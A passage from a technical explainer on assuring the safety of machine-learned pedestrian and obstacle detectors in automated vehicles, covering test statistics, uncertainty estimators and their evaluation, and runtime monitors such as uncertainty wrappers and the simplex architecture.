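| Rain by day | 1 in 5,000 | 6% | 22% |
| Rain at night | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 13% |
| **All encounters** | | **1 in 19,800** | **1 in 5,300** |

The detector comfortably meets the requirement of 1 in 10,000 in the dry city but fails it in the wet one, where rain at night accounts for 13% of encounters and about 70% of misses.

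In practice, the team doesn't know the rates in the second column and has only its test results. Suppose all 29,956 test encounters came from the dry city and none was a miss. About 600 of them took place in rain at night, which supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 200 in that situation. If the component misses only in that situation, its miss rate in the wet city could be as high as 0.13 times 1 in 200, or about 1 in 1,500, even though the same test supports a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the dry city. In general, the limit from a test without misses has to be multiplied by the largest ratio of any situation's frequency in use to its frequency in the test, which here is 13% divided by 2%, or 6.5. If a situation never occurred in the test, the test sets no limit on its miss rate.

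Drawing the test encounters in the wet city's proportions would solve the problem, but the manufacturer may not know them. Customers may use the function differently from test drivers, and a manufacturer entering a new market often has only weather statistics and traffic counts. Some assessors therefore keep a separate degree of belief for each situation instead of relying on one total. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment is for software. The calculation for the two cities is valid only if the table's three situations cover everything that affects the detector. If wet tram rails also cause it to fail and only the wet city has trams, even 1 in 1,500 is too optimistic.

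### Evidence after retraining

The trials also have to be run on one unchanged detector. Retraining a network to correct a weakness may alter all the parameters, including those that earlier correct answers depended on. Littlewood and Strigini described the problem for conventional software, where a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to the harm it may do. To be confident that the repaired program is at least as reliable as before, one has to run it for a long time without a failure.

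A recorded test set helps, because the team can run the new version on the old recordings. This works well for a detector but less well for a whole car, because a car that brakes earlier changes what happens next. The recordings also lose value with repeated use. If the team adds a missed encounter to the training data, a later correct answer on that encounter provides little evidence about others. If the team keeps retraining until a version passes, it also needs to apply the correction for repeated testing described earlier.

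Developers often point to steady improvement over many versions. Reliability growth models extrapolate such trends, but they still require long tests. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a command and control system that was repaired after each failure. By the 40th failure, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th the ratio was 70. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so each further improvement takes longer. Butler and Finelli extrapolated another program's trend to the reliability required for flight control. They found that 23 faults would have to be removed and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

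For driverless cars, the trend usually tracked is the rate of disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the automation. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, explain why a falling rate is not evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes overlook a danger, and as the car improves they may trust it more and react less reliably. A falling average also does not mean that every update was an improvement. The latest version, which customers will use, may be much worse than its predecessor, and the model cannot reflect this until failures occur. The paper therefore recommends using the model's forecasts to plan tests.

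The 2020 study by Zhao and colleagues carries evidence from one version to the next by adding the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that were enough to claim parity with human drivers, the new version needs the following distance for the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles |
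|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Even a doubt of 1% requires more than a quarter of the original distance. With a doubt of 20%, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because the 90% belief in a very safe design applied to the old version, and the assessor transfers it to the new one only through the weaker belief that the update did no harm. An assessor who can justify the 90% for the new version directly would do better to start again with 69 million miles. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city that is probably no more dangerous.

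Under this model, a very long clean record for the old version can even increase the testing that the new one needs. Under the worst-case prior, the old version has that record because it was exceptionally safe, and the new version is not. The assessor can add the two records together only if completely certain that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues write that an argument establishing this for learned components has yet to be invented and may be infeasible, though they suggest that training restrictions, simulation tests and regression test libraries could support one.

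Later work relies on similar assumptions. Salako and Muhammad summarise a 2022 study that counts safe operation before a change as evidence about the system after it, assuming the change is an improvement, and a 2024 study that uses prior confidence that the software has no faults. An assessor might justify such confidence for a short program that applies the brakes, but hardly for a pedestrian detector, which can be expected to miss someone eventually. Salako and Muhammad restrict their own results to the period between significant updates.

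## Controlled experiments on uncertainty estimates

Engineers have to expect a pedestrian detector to miss someone eventually, so it would help if its output also indicated when a miss was likely. Researchers test whether a network's uncertainty estimates can do this by running controlled experiments. They change the data in a known way, for example by blurring test images or swapping training labels, and check whether the estimates change as expected.

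### How the main estimators work

The simplest estimate is the probability that the network itself reports. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Normally $T$ is 1, and the highest probability serves as the confidence. With scores of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "no pedestrian", the confidence is 95%. Temperature scaling corrects a network that is overconfident after training. The team chooses the value of $T$ that best fits separate validation data. Setting $T=2$ lowers the confidence in the example to 82%. The same $T$ applies to every image, so temperature scaling can only correct overconfidence that is typical of the validation data.

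Like a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout produces several predictions for each image, but it uses a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the trained network is in use, so the predictions vary when the network processes the same image repeatedly.

An evidential network estimates uncertainty in a single pass. It outputs an amount of evidence $e_k\geq 0$ for each of $K$ classes, to which 1 is usually added to give $\alpha_k=e_k+1$. If $S$ is the sum of all $\alpha_k$, the probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$ and the uncertainty is $K/S$. With two classes, evidence of 8 for "pedestrian" and 0 against gives a probability of 90% and an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 89 and 9 gives the same probability, but the uncertainty falls to 0.02 because there is more evidence in total.

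Distance-based scores measure how far an image is from the training data. The Mahalanobis method records the average $\mu_c$ of the network's internal features $h$ for each class $c$, together with their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary. The distance of a new image from class $c$ is

$$d_c=\sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)}$$

A large distance from every class suggests that an image is unfamiliar. But if the network computes almost the same features for a man in a wheelchair as for the bollards in its training data, the distance is small and the score does not flag the image. Density-based scores, which estimate how common an image's features were in training, have the same weakness.

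| Estimator | Extra work in development | Extra work in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | None |
| Temperature scaling | Fitting one number on validation data | Practically none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | Repeated passes, for example 50 per image |
| Deep ensemble of $N$ networks | $N$ training runs | $N$ passes and $N$ times the memory |
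| Evidential network | A different training objective | Practically none |
| Distance-based score | Calculating feature statistics | One distance per class |

Repeatedly training a large language model usually takes too much compute, so Grünefeld and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty from how strongly the prediction would change if the parameters changed slightly. This takes one forward and one backward pass through an unmodified network.

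### How researchers grade the estimates

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the outputs into bins by confidence and calculate the gap between average confidence and the share of correct outputs in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. The example below uses an invented detector with 1,000 outputs.

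| Average confidence | Outputs | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 50% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 75% | 200 | 65% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 95% | 600 | 90% | 5 points | 3 points |
| | | | **ECE** | **6 points (0.06)** |

Overall, 77% of these outputs are correct. A network that reported 77% confidence for every output would have an ECE of zero, although its confidence would be useless for finding errors. ECE can also be low when a network is underconfident by day and overconfident at night, because the two deviations cancel in the average.

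A very low ECE can still be too high for a safety requirement. For example, if a detector outputs 99.99% confidence in every encounter and is right in 99.89% of them, its ECE is only 0.001, but it makes 11 errors per 10,000 encounters when its confidence implies 1.

Proper scoring rules evaluate each reported probability against the outcome, so that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability that the output is correct and $y$ is 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The logarithmic score is $-\ln$ of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so it penalises confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. Lower is better for both. Each score combines calibration with the ability to separate right from wrong outputs, so a poor score does not show which of the two is weak.

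The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only how well the uncertainty estimates separate wrong outputs from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 corresponds to chance and 1 to perfect separation.

| Invented detector | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
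|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as in the table above | 0.06 | 0.154 | 0.74 |
| Same detector after correcting each bin | 0 | 0.150 | 0.74 |
| 77% confidence for every output | 0 | 0.177 | 0.50 |

AUROC does not measure how many errors a network makes, so a network with many easily recognised errors can score better than one with a few that are hard to recognise. All these measures also average over the test set. If wheelchair users account for 1 encounter in 20,000, confidently missing every one of them adds at most 0.00005 to the Brier score. In object detection, researchers who score only the reported boxes leave out everyone the detector misses, as in the railway coverage figures.

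### Calibration under artificial distribution shift

The best-known experiment on calibration under distribution shift appears in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly distorted versions of it. They rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10 and the larger, 1,000-class ImageNet at five levels of severity. They also used news texts and records of ad clicks.

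Accuracy and calibration generally worsened with every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling did well on undistorted data but lost much of its advantage on distorted data, as expected, since it is fitted to undistorted data. Deep ensembles ranked first on most measures, and about five members provided most of the benefit. Toure and Stephens cite a 2020 comparison by Gustafsson and colleagues that is closer to driving practice, because the networks moved from synthetic to real data. Ensembles again gave better-calibrated estimates than Monte Carlo dropout.

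A larger comparison weakens the case for any single best method. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 methods and evaluated them on 13 tasks. They could run 18 of the methods on ImageNet, all with the same type of network.

| Task on ImageNet | Result |
|---|---|
| Separating wrong answers from right ones | Most methods within 0.014 AUROC of plain softmax |
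| Calibration | Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation much better than plain softmax |
| Recognising corrupted images | Mahalanobis method best; a related density method worst, with an AUROC of 0.675 |
| Matching disagreement among human labellers | Almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 |

The Mahalanobis method succeeded because it was the only method tuned on the same type and severity of corruption used in the test. Its advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues raised the severity by one level.

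On ImageNet, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers remained almost constant as corruption became more severe, even though accuracy fell below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 the AUROC fell along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of images in ImageNet may prevent this decline. Their main comparison of calibration under corruption uses only the mildest of the five levels, so it is weaker evidence about robustness than the AUROC results.

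Risk can also change while the AUROC stays constant. Suppose that 10% of wrong answers have high enough confidence for the system to act on them. At 78.5% accuracy, which the plain network had on clean images, the system acts on a wrong answer for about 2% of images. At 25% accuracy, it does so for 7.5%, even with the same AUROC.

### How far the two estimates can be separated in practice

Mucsányi and colleagues also measured how strongly the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the entropy decomposition correlate in practice. The formula and the ensemble size link the two estimates by construction. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that provide both. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Images with a high aleatoric estimate therefore almost always had a high epistemic estimate too.

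Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and networks have had less opportunity to learn about them. To estimate how much correlation this could explain, Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement among human labellers with the networks' epistemic estimates and found a correlation of at most 0.45. This figure is reliable only if the epistemic estimates are good, because noise in them would lower the correlation.

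The Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of a plain network had a correlation of only 0.15. But the Mahalanobis distance could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images, so the low correlation may partly reflect its lack of information about errors.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object to using correlation to test whether estimates separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. If the two occur together in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must also correlate. De Jong and colleagues propose changing one source of uncertainty at a time and checking which estimate changes.

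To change epistemic uncertainty, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. To change aleatoric uncertainty, they randomly swapped between 0% and 100% of the training labels. Nobody can observe the true uncertainties $U_a$ and $U_e$, so the loss of accuracy in each experiment stands in for them. With $u_a$ and $u_e$ for the network's estimates and $\rho$ for correlation, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error is

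$$\mathrm{UDE}=\tfrac14\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1|+|\rho(u_e,U_e)-1|+|\rho(u_a,U_e)|+|\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)$$

A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. A network that gave its total uncertainty for both estimates would score 0.5, because both estimates would respond to both changes. Two estimates that responded to neither change would also score 0.5. A useful separation must therefore score clearly below 0.5.

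De Jong and colleagues tested four methods on two image datasets, chemical measurements of wine, and recordings of brain activity. The methods included DropConnect, which switches off connections instead of neurons, and Flipout, which resamples some of the parameters from a learned distribution. They tried both the entropy decomposition and a version in which the network predicts a variance for its raw scores.

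| Method | Average UDE, entropy | Average UDE, predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.434 | 0.590 |

Flipout has a lower average than deep ensembles, although De Jong and colleagues call deep ensembles the best method. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble had the highest error of the four entropy versions. The entropy versions score below 0.5, mostly by a small margin, but none of the predicted-variance versions does.

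Much of the trouble came from the aleatoric estimate, which should have stayed constant as the training set grew because the images remained equally ambiguous. In de Jong and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 it rose, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had observed a fall in a similar experiment. The results may have differed because de Jong and colleagues trained longer on the smaller sets, which gives a network time to become confident about a few examples.

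An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet gave a better result. Its epistemic estimate closely tracked the amount of data (correlation 0.97) and hardly responded to swapped labels (0.015). But its aleatoric estimate responded to the amount of data almost as strongly as to the labels. A team developing a braking system could therefore take a rise in the epistemic estimate more seriously than a high aleatoric estimate, which would not prove that the team needs a better camera. However, the experiment measures averages over a whole test set, and the car has to interpret individual images.

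### Pretrained networks and medical images

Many teams now adapt a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, to their own task instead of training from scratch. De Jong and colleagues tested this on a small scale by fine-tuning three copies of one ImageNet network on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimates became much smaller, and the error rose to 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Each estimate now had a correlation above 0.9 with the wrong source of uncertainty.

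The copies probably agreed because they started from the same parameters. If a manufacturer builds an ensemble of driving networks on one foundation model, the networks may likewise all lack whatever that model failed to learn. The experiment used small photographs, so it does not measure how serious this problem would be in driving.

Toure and Stephens found a similar effect when they corrupted training labels. Their class-by-class epistemic score rose less than mutual information did, as it should, but only when they trained the entire network with a distribution over its parameters. With a pretrained network, both scores became less reliable.

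Their medical experiment used 39,970 photographs of the retina from three public collections. They kept all images of each patient in the same part of the data, so that the network could not score better by recognising patients. The network assigned one of four grades and was right in about 80% of cases. Their main measure counted serious cases that the software classified as harmless without referring them for human review. This suits the purpose better than ECE, which gives a missed serious case the same weight as a false alarm.

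The published reduction in missed serious cases summarises performance over every possible number of referrals. A hospital chooses one number, and the reduction at that number may be larger or smaller. Similarly, a braking system has to work at its actual operating point, not on average over all possible ones.

### Ambiguous questions

Benchmarks that leave out ambiguous cases can overstate how well an uncertainty estimate works. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that existing estimators for language models worked well on questions with one correct answer but performed close to random on ambiguous data.

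When a question has only one right answer, any spread in the model's answers indicates a lack of knowledge. An ambiguous question has several acceptable answers, so a model that has learned them all should also spread its probability across them. High total uncertainty on such a question can therefore mean that the model has learned all the answers or none of them. Grünefeld and colleagues also found that results depended on the type of question. Their results were poor on factual recall, but combining the aleatoric and epistemic estimates gave an average AUROC of 0.63 on questions likely to elicit plausible falsehoods.

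The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues more broadly that most current methods for language models measure whether a model's answers agree with each other rather than whether they are correct, so they miss errors that a model makes consistently. An ensemble for pedestrian detection fails in the same way when every member mistakes the man in the wheelchair for street furniture.

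In the braking example, a test set of clear images would overstate how well uncertainty identifies missing knowledge, because even a well-trained detector should be unsure about a grey column in heavy rain. The team would need both ambiguous but familiar images and clear but unfamiliar ones to find out whether the detector's uncertainty estimates can distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge.

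### The dispute over evidential networks

Evidential networks are attractive for vehicles because they are designed to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately in a single pass. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many researchers consider them state of the art for detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing new training data. The main objection is that their epistemic estimate does not measure a lack of knowledge.

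Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, analysed what the training objective rewards. It usually contains a term that pulls the network towards reporting no evidence, and developers choose the weight $\lambda$ of this term. For a broad class of these methods, Shen and colleagues proved that the ideal network reports

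$$\alpha_k(x)=1+\frac{p(k\mid x)}{\lambda}$$

where $p(k\mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for image $x$. The total evidence is therefore $1/\lambda$, and the number of training images does not appear in the formula.

If the true probability of a pedestrian is 90% and $\lambda=0.1$, the ideal network reports 9 units of evidence for a pedestrian and 1 against, giving an epistemic value of 0.038 nats. With $\lambda=0.01$, it reports 90 and 10, and the value is 0.0048 nats. A developer can thus reduce the epistemic estimate to an eighth by changing only $\lambda$, whereas collecting more data would not reduce it.

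Experiments on real images agreed with the theory. As Shen and colleagues increased the training data, accuracy improved but the epistemic estimate remained nearly constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with $\lambda$, even though the images were the same. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which would explain the networks' good benchmark results. They propose training several networks on different subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the variation between them. The car still needs only a single pass, but developers again have to train several networks.

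Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), who defend the method, accept part of this criticism in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They agree that the estimate does not fall to zero with unlimited data, but reinterpret it as distributional uncertainty, meaning doubt about an input's class probabilities while the network's parameters stay fixed. An ensemble measures doubt about the parameters instead, so in their view the two estimates should not be expected to agree.

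They support this by reporting that the evidential value rises and falls with mutual information and variance. But they calculate all three from the same network's output, and each is roughly proportional to $1/S$ when there is much evidence. The agreement therefore follows largely from the formulas and is only weak evidence that the value has the right meaning. Their finding that all three rose when they corrupted the images more severely is more informative.

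Liu and colleagues' benchmark results are mixed. On a 100-point measure related to AUROC, their uncertainty value scored 92.6 at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, compared with 85.0 for the best earlier evidential method. It scored 85.4 at separating CIFAR-10 images from a more similar set of photographs, below the earlier method's 87.7. The results also varied by 5 to 6 points between runs. They took the results of competing methods from earlier papers or published networks, so differences in training may account for some of the gaps.

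*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to model user clicks, accepts the theoretical objection but treats the uncertainty estimate as a useful heuristic. It prevents excessive certainty by ending training early and rewarding a wider spread. A braking team could then use the estimate as it would use an ensemble's disagreement, only as a warning signal and only after testing it.

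### From benchmark results to a safety claim

A benchmark can help the braking team choose which estimator to try first, although rankings may differ between datasets. For nine of the thirteen tasks that Mucsányi and colleagues examined, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of at most 0.5. They recommend testing at the scale and in the domain of the final application. They used classification datasets because larger detection datasets with several independent labels per image were not available to them. A pedestrian detector must find and locate a person as well as classify them.

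The experimenter also decides what changes. Simulated snow, noise and blur alter the whole picture but leave the person's shape and the street's layout unchanged. A real shift may consist of a new type of scooter, which a benchmark will include only if its designers have thought of it. Even for a known shift, the proportions are artificial. Mucsányi and colleagues tested the recognition of corrupted images on a set in which half the images were corrupted, whereas on the road the proportion might be 1 in 1,000. Converting an AUROC from such a test into a failure rate requires knowledge of the operational profile.

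A controlled experiment is more conclusive when an uncertainty estimate fails than when it succeeds. For example, a team might darken images until the detector misses people. If the estimated uncertainty does not rise, the safety case cannot rely on the estimate at night, but a rise shows only that the estimate responds to artificial darkness.

The team would learn more by testing its own final detector and counting confident misses separately for each condition. It should also exclude some types of corruption from all tuning, so that the test includes at least one kind of change the detector was not prepared for. If the team then observes no confident misses in 3,000 independent encounters with simulated fog, the rule of three puts the rate of such misses in that simulation below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. To apply this figure to a foggy street, the safety case must also give evidence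 that the simulation reproduces what makes real fog difficult for the detector.

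## Trials of monitors that reject uncertain outputs

An uncertainty estimate protects a pedestrian only if the car acts on it. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a component while the system runs. It scores the uncertainty of each input or output, and if the score exceeds a threshold, it rejects the output and switches the system to a simpler behaviour that engineers can show to be safe by conventional methods. In the braking example, the car could slow to 20 km/h until the monitor accepts the detector's output again.

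*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for an ensemble of agents that learned by trial and error which action to take. The system follows the ensemble while its members agree and switches to a backup policy when their disagreement exceeds a threshold. This prevents harm only if high disagreement coincides with higher risk and is detected early enough for the system to reach a safe state. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres before a monitor that needs one second of images can decide.

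Eilers and colleagues also point out a source of false alarms. If an agent can pass an obstacle safely on either side, well-trained ensemble members may disagree about which side to choose. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the ensemble's disagreement in the most similar familiar situation.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for judging a monitor. The safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, the residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and the availability cost is the useful performance lost when the monitor intervenes. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), researchers obtain such figures for a whole system by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor.

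### The residual risk

If a component makes errors at rate $e$ and the monitor catches a share $c$ of them, the rate of errors that get through is

$$r = e\,(1-c)$$

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 1 encounter in 1,000, ten times the rate the requirement allows. If a monitor catches 90% of those misses, the detector and monitor together miss 1 encounter in 10,000, which meets the requirement.

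The team still has to show that the monitor catches at least 90% of errors. If it caught only 90%, it would catch $n$ independent errors in a row with probability $0.9^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=29$. The team therefore needs to observe 29 errors and see the monitor catch them all. At one error per 1,000 encounters, that takes about 29,000 encounters, almost as many as the 29,956 that the zero-failure bound requires when the detector and monitor are tested as one unit. The monitor allows a worse detector to meet the target, but it hardly reduces the testing.

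If the monitor misses one error, the team must test it on 46 errors instead of 29. Even a monitor that catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. The team also needs evidence for the error rate of 1 in 1,000, and if it shows each of the two figures with 95% confidence, it can be only 90% confident that both hold.

The team can avoid most of this driving if it can provoke errors, for example with dummies in artificial fog on a test track. It might then collect 29 errors in a week. But the 90% figure would apply only to the kinds of error it provoked, and the team would have to argue in the safety case that the monitor catches the detector's errors on the road equally well.

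Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues extend the calculation to cover use outside the intended conditions in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022). Their example component recognises stop signs in Germany. The target is to show with 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. They estimate that 0.05% of uses fall outside the intended scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France. They assume that the component always fails in such cases, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope. The following table shows how each further consideration changes the failure rate that the test may support.

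| Consideration added | Highest permitted failure rate in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses are out of scope | 0.15% |
| A monitor caught 85 of about 200 failures | 0.21% |
| A position check recognises most trips abroad | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The monitor caught 42.5% of the failures, but at 99.99% confidence this result supports a claim of only 30%. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a failure, which cancels the entire benefit of the monitor and the position check.

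### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is a monitor that rejects inputs that differ too much from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes single unusual inputs from shifts that appear only in aggregated data. A lighting failure in a warehouse changes a robot's images immediately, while growing plants change an agricultural robot's images over weeks. A detector therefore has to compare data over both short and long periods.

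Unfamiliar inputs and errors overlap only partly. A network may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore tested three monitors with different tasks on a runway detector:

- The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within the specified landing approach.
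- The second was an out-of-distribution detector that measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in each image, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training images.
- The third examined values in the detector's last internal layer and rejected those outside the ranges that had accompanied correct detections in training.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the detector's training data. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or placed the box too inaccurately. All figures in the table are percentages of the whole test set. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the wrong images that a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number at random.

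| Monitor | Wrong images caught | Wrong images accepted | Correct images rejected | Caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Approach conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the number of accepted images that the detector got wrong, mainly by rejecting 41% of all images. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the remaining images, compared with 20.2% of all images. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance. The comparison is a slightly unfair test of the first monitor, which is meant to reject landings outside the specified approach even if the detector would have handled them.

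Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images. The out-of-distribution detector rejected almost every image with added noise, including, at the mildest level, the 68% that the runway detector still processed correctly. With a medium frosted blur, the runway detector was wrong on 38.6% of the images, but the out-of-distribution detector caught only 6.0 percentage points of that 38.6%. The four image properties it used were apparently poor indicators of that kind of damage.

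Kläs and colleagues argue that nobody can justify an absolute catch rate for an advanced out-of-distribution detector, because there is no representative sample of the inputs it should reject. They recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence but doubt that their catch rates belong in the residual-risk calculation. Data on where cars travel, however, can show how often a position check will work.

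### Errors that component and monitor share

The $c$ in the formula is a share of the component's errors, so a monitor that recognises 90% of unusual images does not necessarily catch 90% of the errors. If the monitor relies on the same information as the component, the same cause can disable both. In the runway trial, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images with the strongest noise, and the monitor of internal values caught only about 1 in 17 of these errors. The noise distorted the internal values the monitor depended on. Dario and colleagues recommend checking the image before the detector processes it.

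An average catch rate can also hide a group of errors that the monitor never catches. Suppose the monitor on the braking car catches every miss except those involving wheelchair users, who account for 10% of misses in the test. The catch rate is 90%, which leaves 1 uncaught miss in 10,000 encounters. In a district around a hospital where wheelchair users are three times as common, the rate rises to 3 in 10,000, although neither the detector nor the monitor has changed. This failure should be expected if both learned from data without wheelchair users.

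Using a different sensor or method for the monitor reduces its overlap with the component it checks. The safety case has to identify what the two still share, such as a power supply, a dirty windscreen or the people who labelled their data.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper surrounds a model and estimates the probability that its current output is wrong. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), the wrapper uses a decision tree to sort situations into groups. Developers then calculate an upper limit on the error rate in each group at a chosen confidence level, using representative data that was not used to build the tree. The wrapper combines this limit with an estimate of whether the system is within its intended scope.

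In an invented example, the tree separates dry daylight from rain at night. The detector missed nobody in 6,000 encounters in dry daylight, which gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the miss rate at 95% confidence. In rain at night it missed 6 people in 300 encounters, or 2%, and the upper limit is about 4%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the car relies on the detector in dry daylight and slows down in rain at night.

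*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers wrappers preferable to ensembles for safety because wrappers take a required confidence level into account. However, the limit is an average over the group, so it can hide a high miss rate for wheelchair users in dry daylight. The estimate also jumps at the boundary between groups, so a slightly different reading from the rain sensor can change it from 0.05% to 4%.

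To evaluate wrappers, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) splits the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{variance}-\text{resolution}+\text{unreliability}$$

The variance depends only on the model's error rate. Resolution measures how well the estimates distinguish safer from riskier cases, and unreliability measures how far they deviate from the observed error rates. For the previous section's invented detector, with a Brier score of 0.154, the variance is 0.177, the resolution 0.028 and the unreliability 0.004 after rounding. Even nearly perfect calibration would therefore hardly help that detector, and a better wrapper would have to separate risky encounters more clearly from safe ones. The study also reports how much of the unreliability comes from overconfidence, the dangerous kind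 of miscalibration.

### The simplex architecture

Wrappers and out-of-distribution detectors are themselves statistical. The simplex architecture instead pairs a capable but unverified component with a simple one that engineers can verify, and the simple one takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply it to obstacle detection. Their safety layer uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric method without machine learning. For an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$, an earlier analysis guarantees detection if

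$$y\geq kx+b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the method's settings. Low obstacles are therefore certain to be detected only at short range, and this determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system ignores an obstacle that the safety layer has found, the safety layer brakes.

Bansal and colleagues tested the safety layer in a driving simulator. To make the learned system ignore a parked obstacle in its lane, they replayed its actions from an empty road. The car collided in all ten runs without the safety layer and stopped in time in all ten runs with it. Ten runs without a collision exclude only collision rates above 26%, so the main evidence for safety is the layer's geometric guarantee. That guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the car's path, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into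 the road.

The paper also shows that the guarantee can fail if the same program prepares the data for both the learned detector and the safety layer. If this program fails, both may overlook the obstacle, and the car may hit it. Bansal and colleagues therefore prohibit the safety layer from using any learned function that the monitored detector depends on. They allow it to use independent functions, such as lane detection in their system.

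### Moving a threshold to new conditions

A team selects an uncertainty threshold on recorded data, but the car then uses it in every kind of weather and traffic. Patel and Jung tested whether thresholds for a LiDAR-based car detector remain valid when conditions differ from those in the recorded data. They trained an ensemble of four networks on each of two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. A detection required matching boxes from at least three networks. One uncertainty score was higher when the boxes overlapped less, and the other was higher when the networks were less confident, on average, that a car was present.

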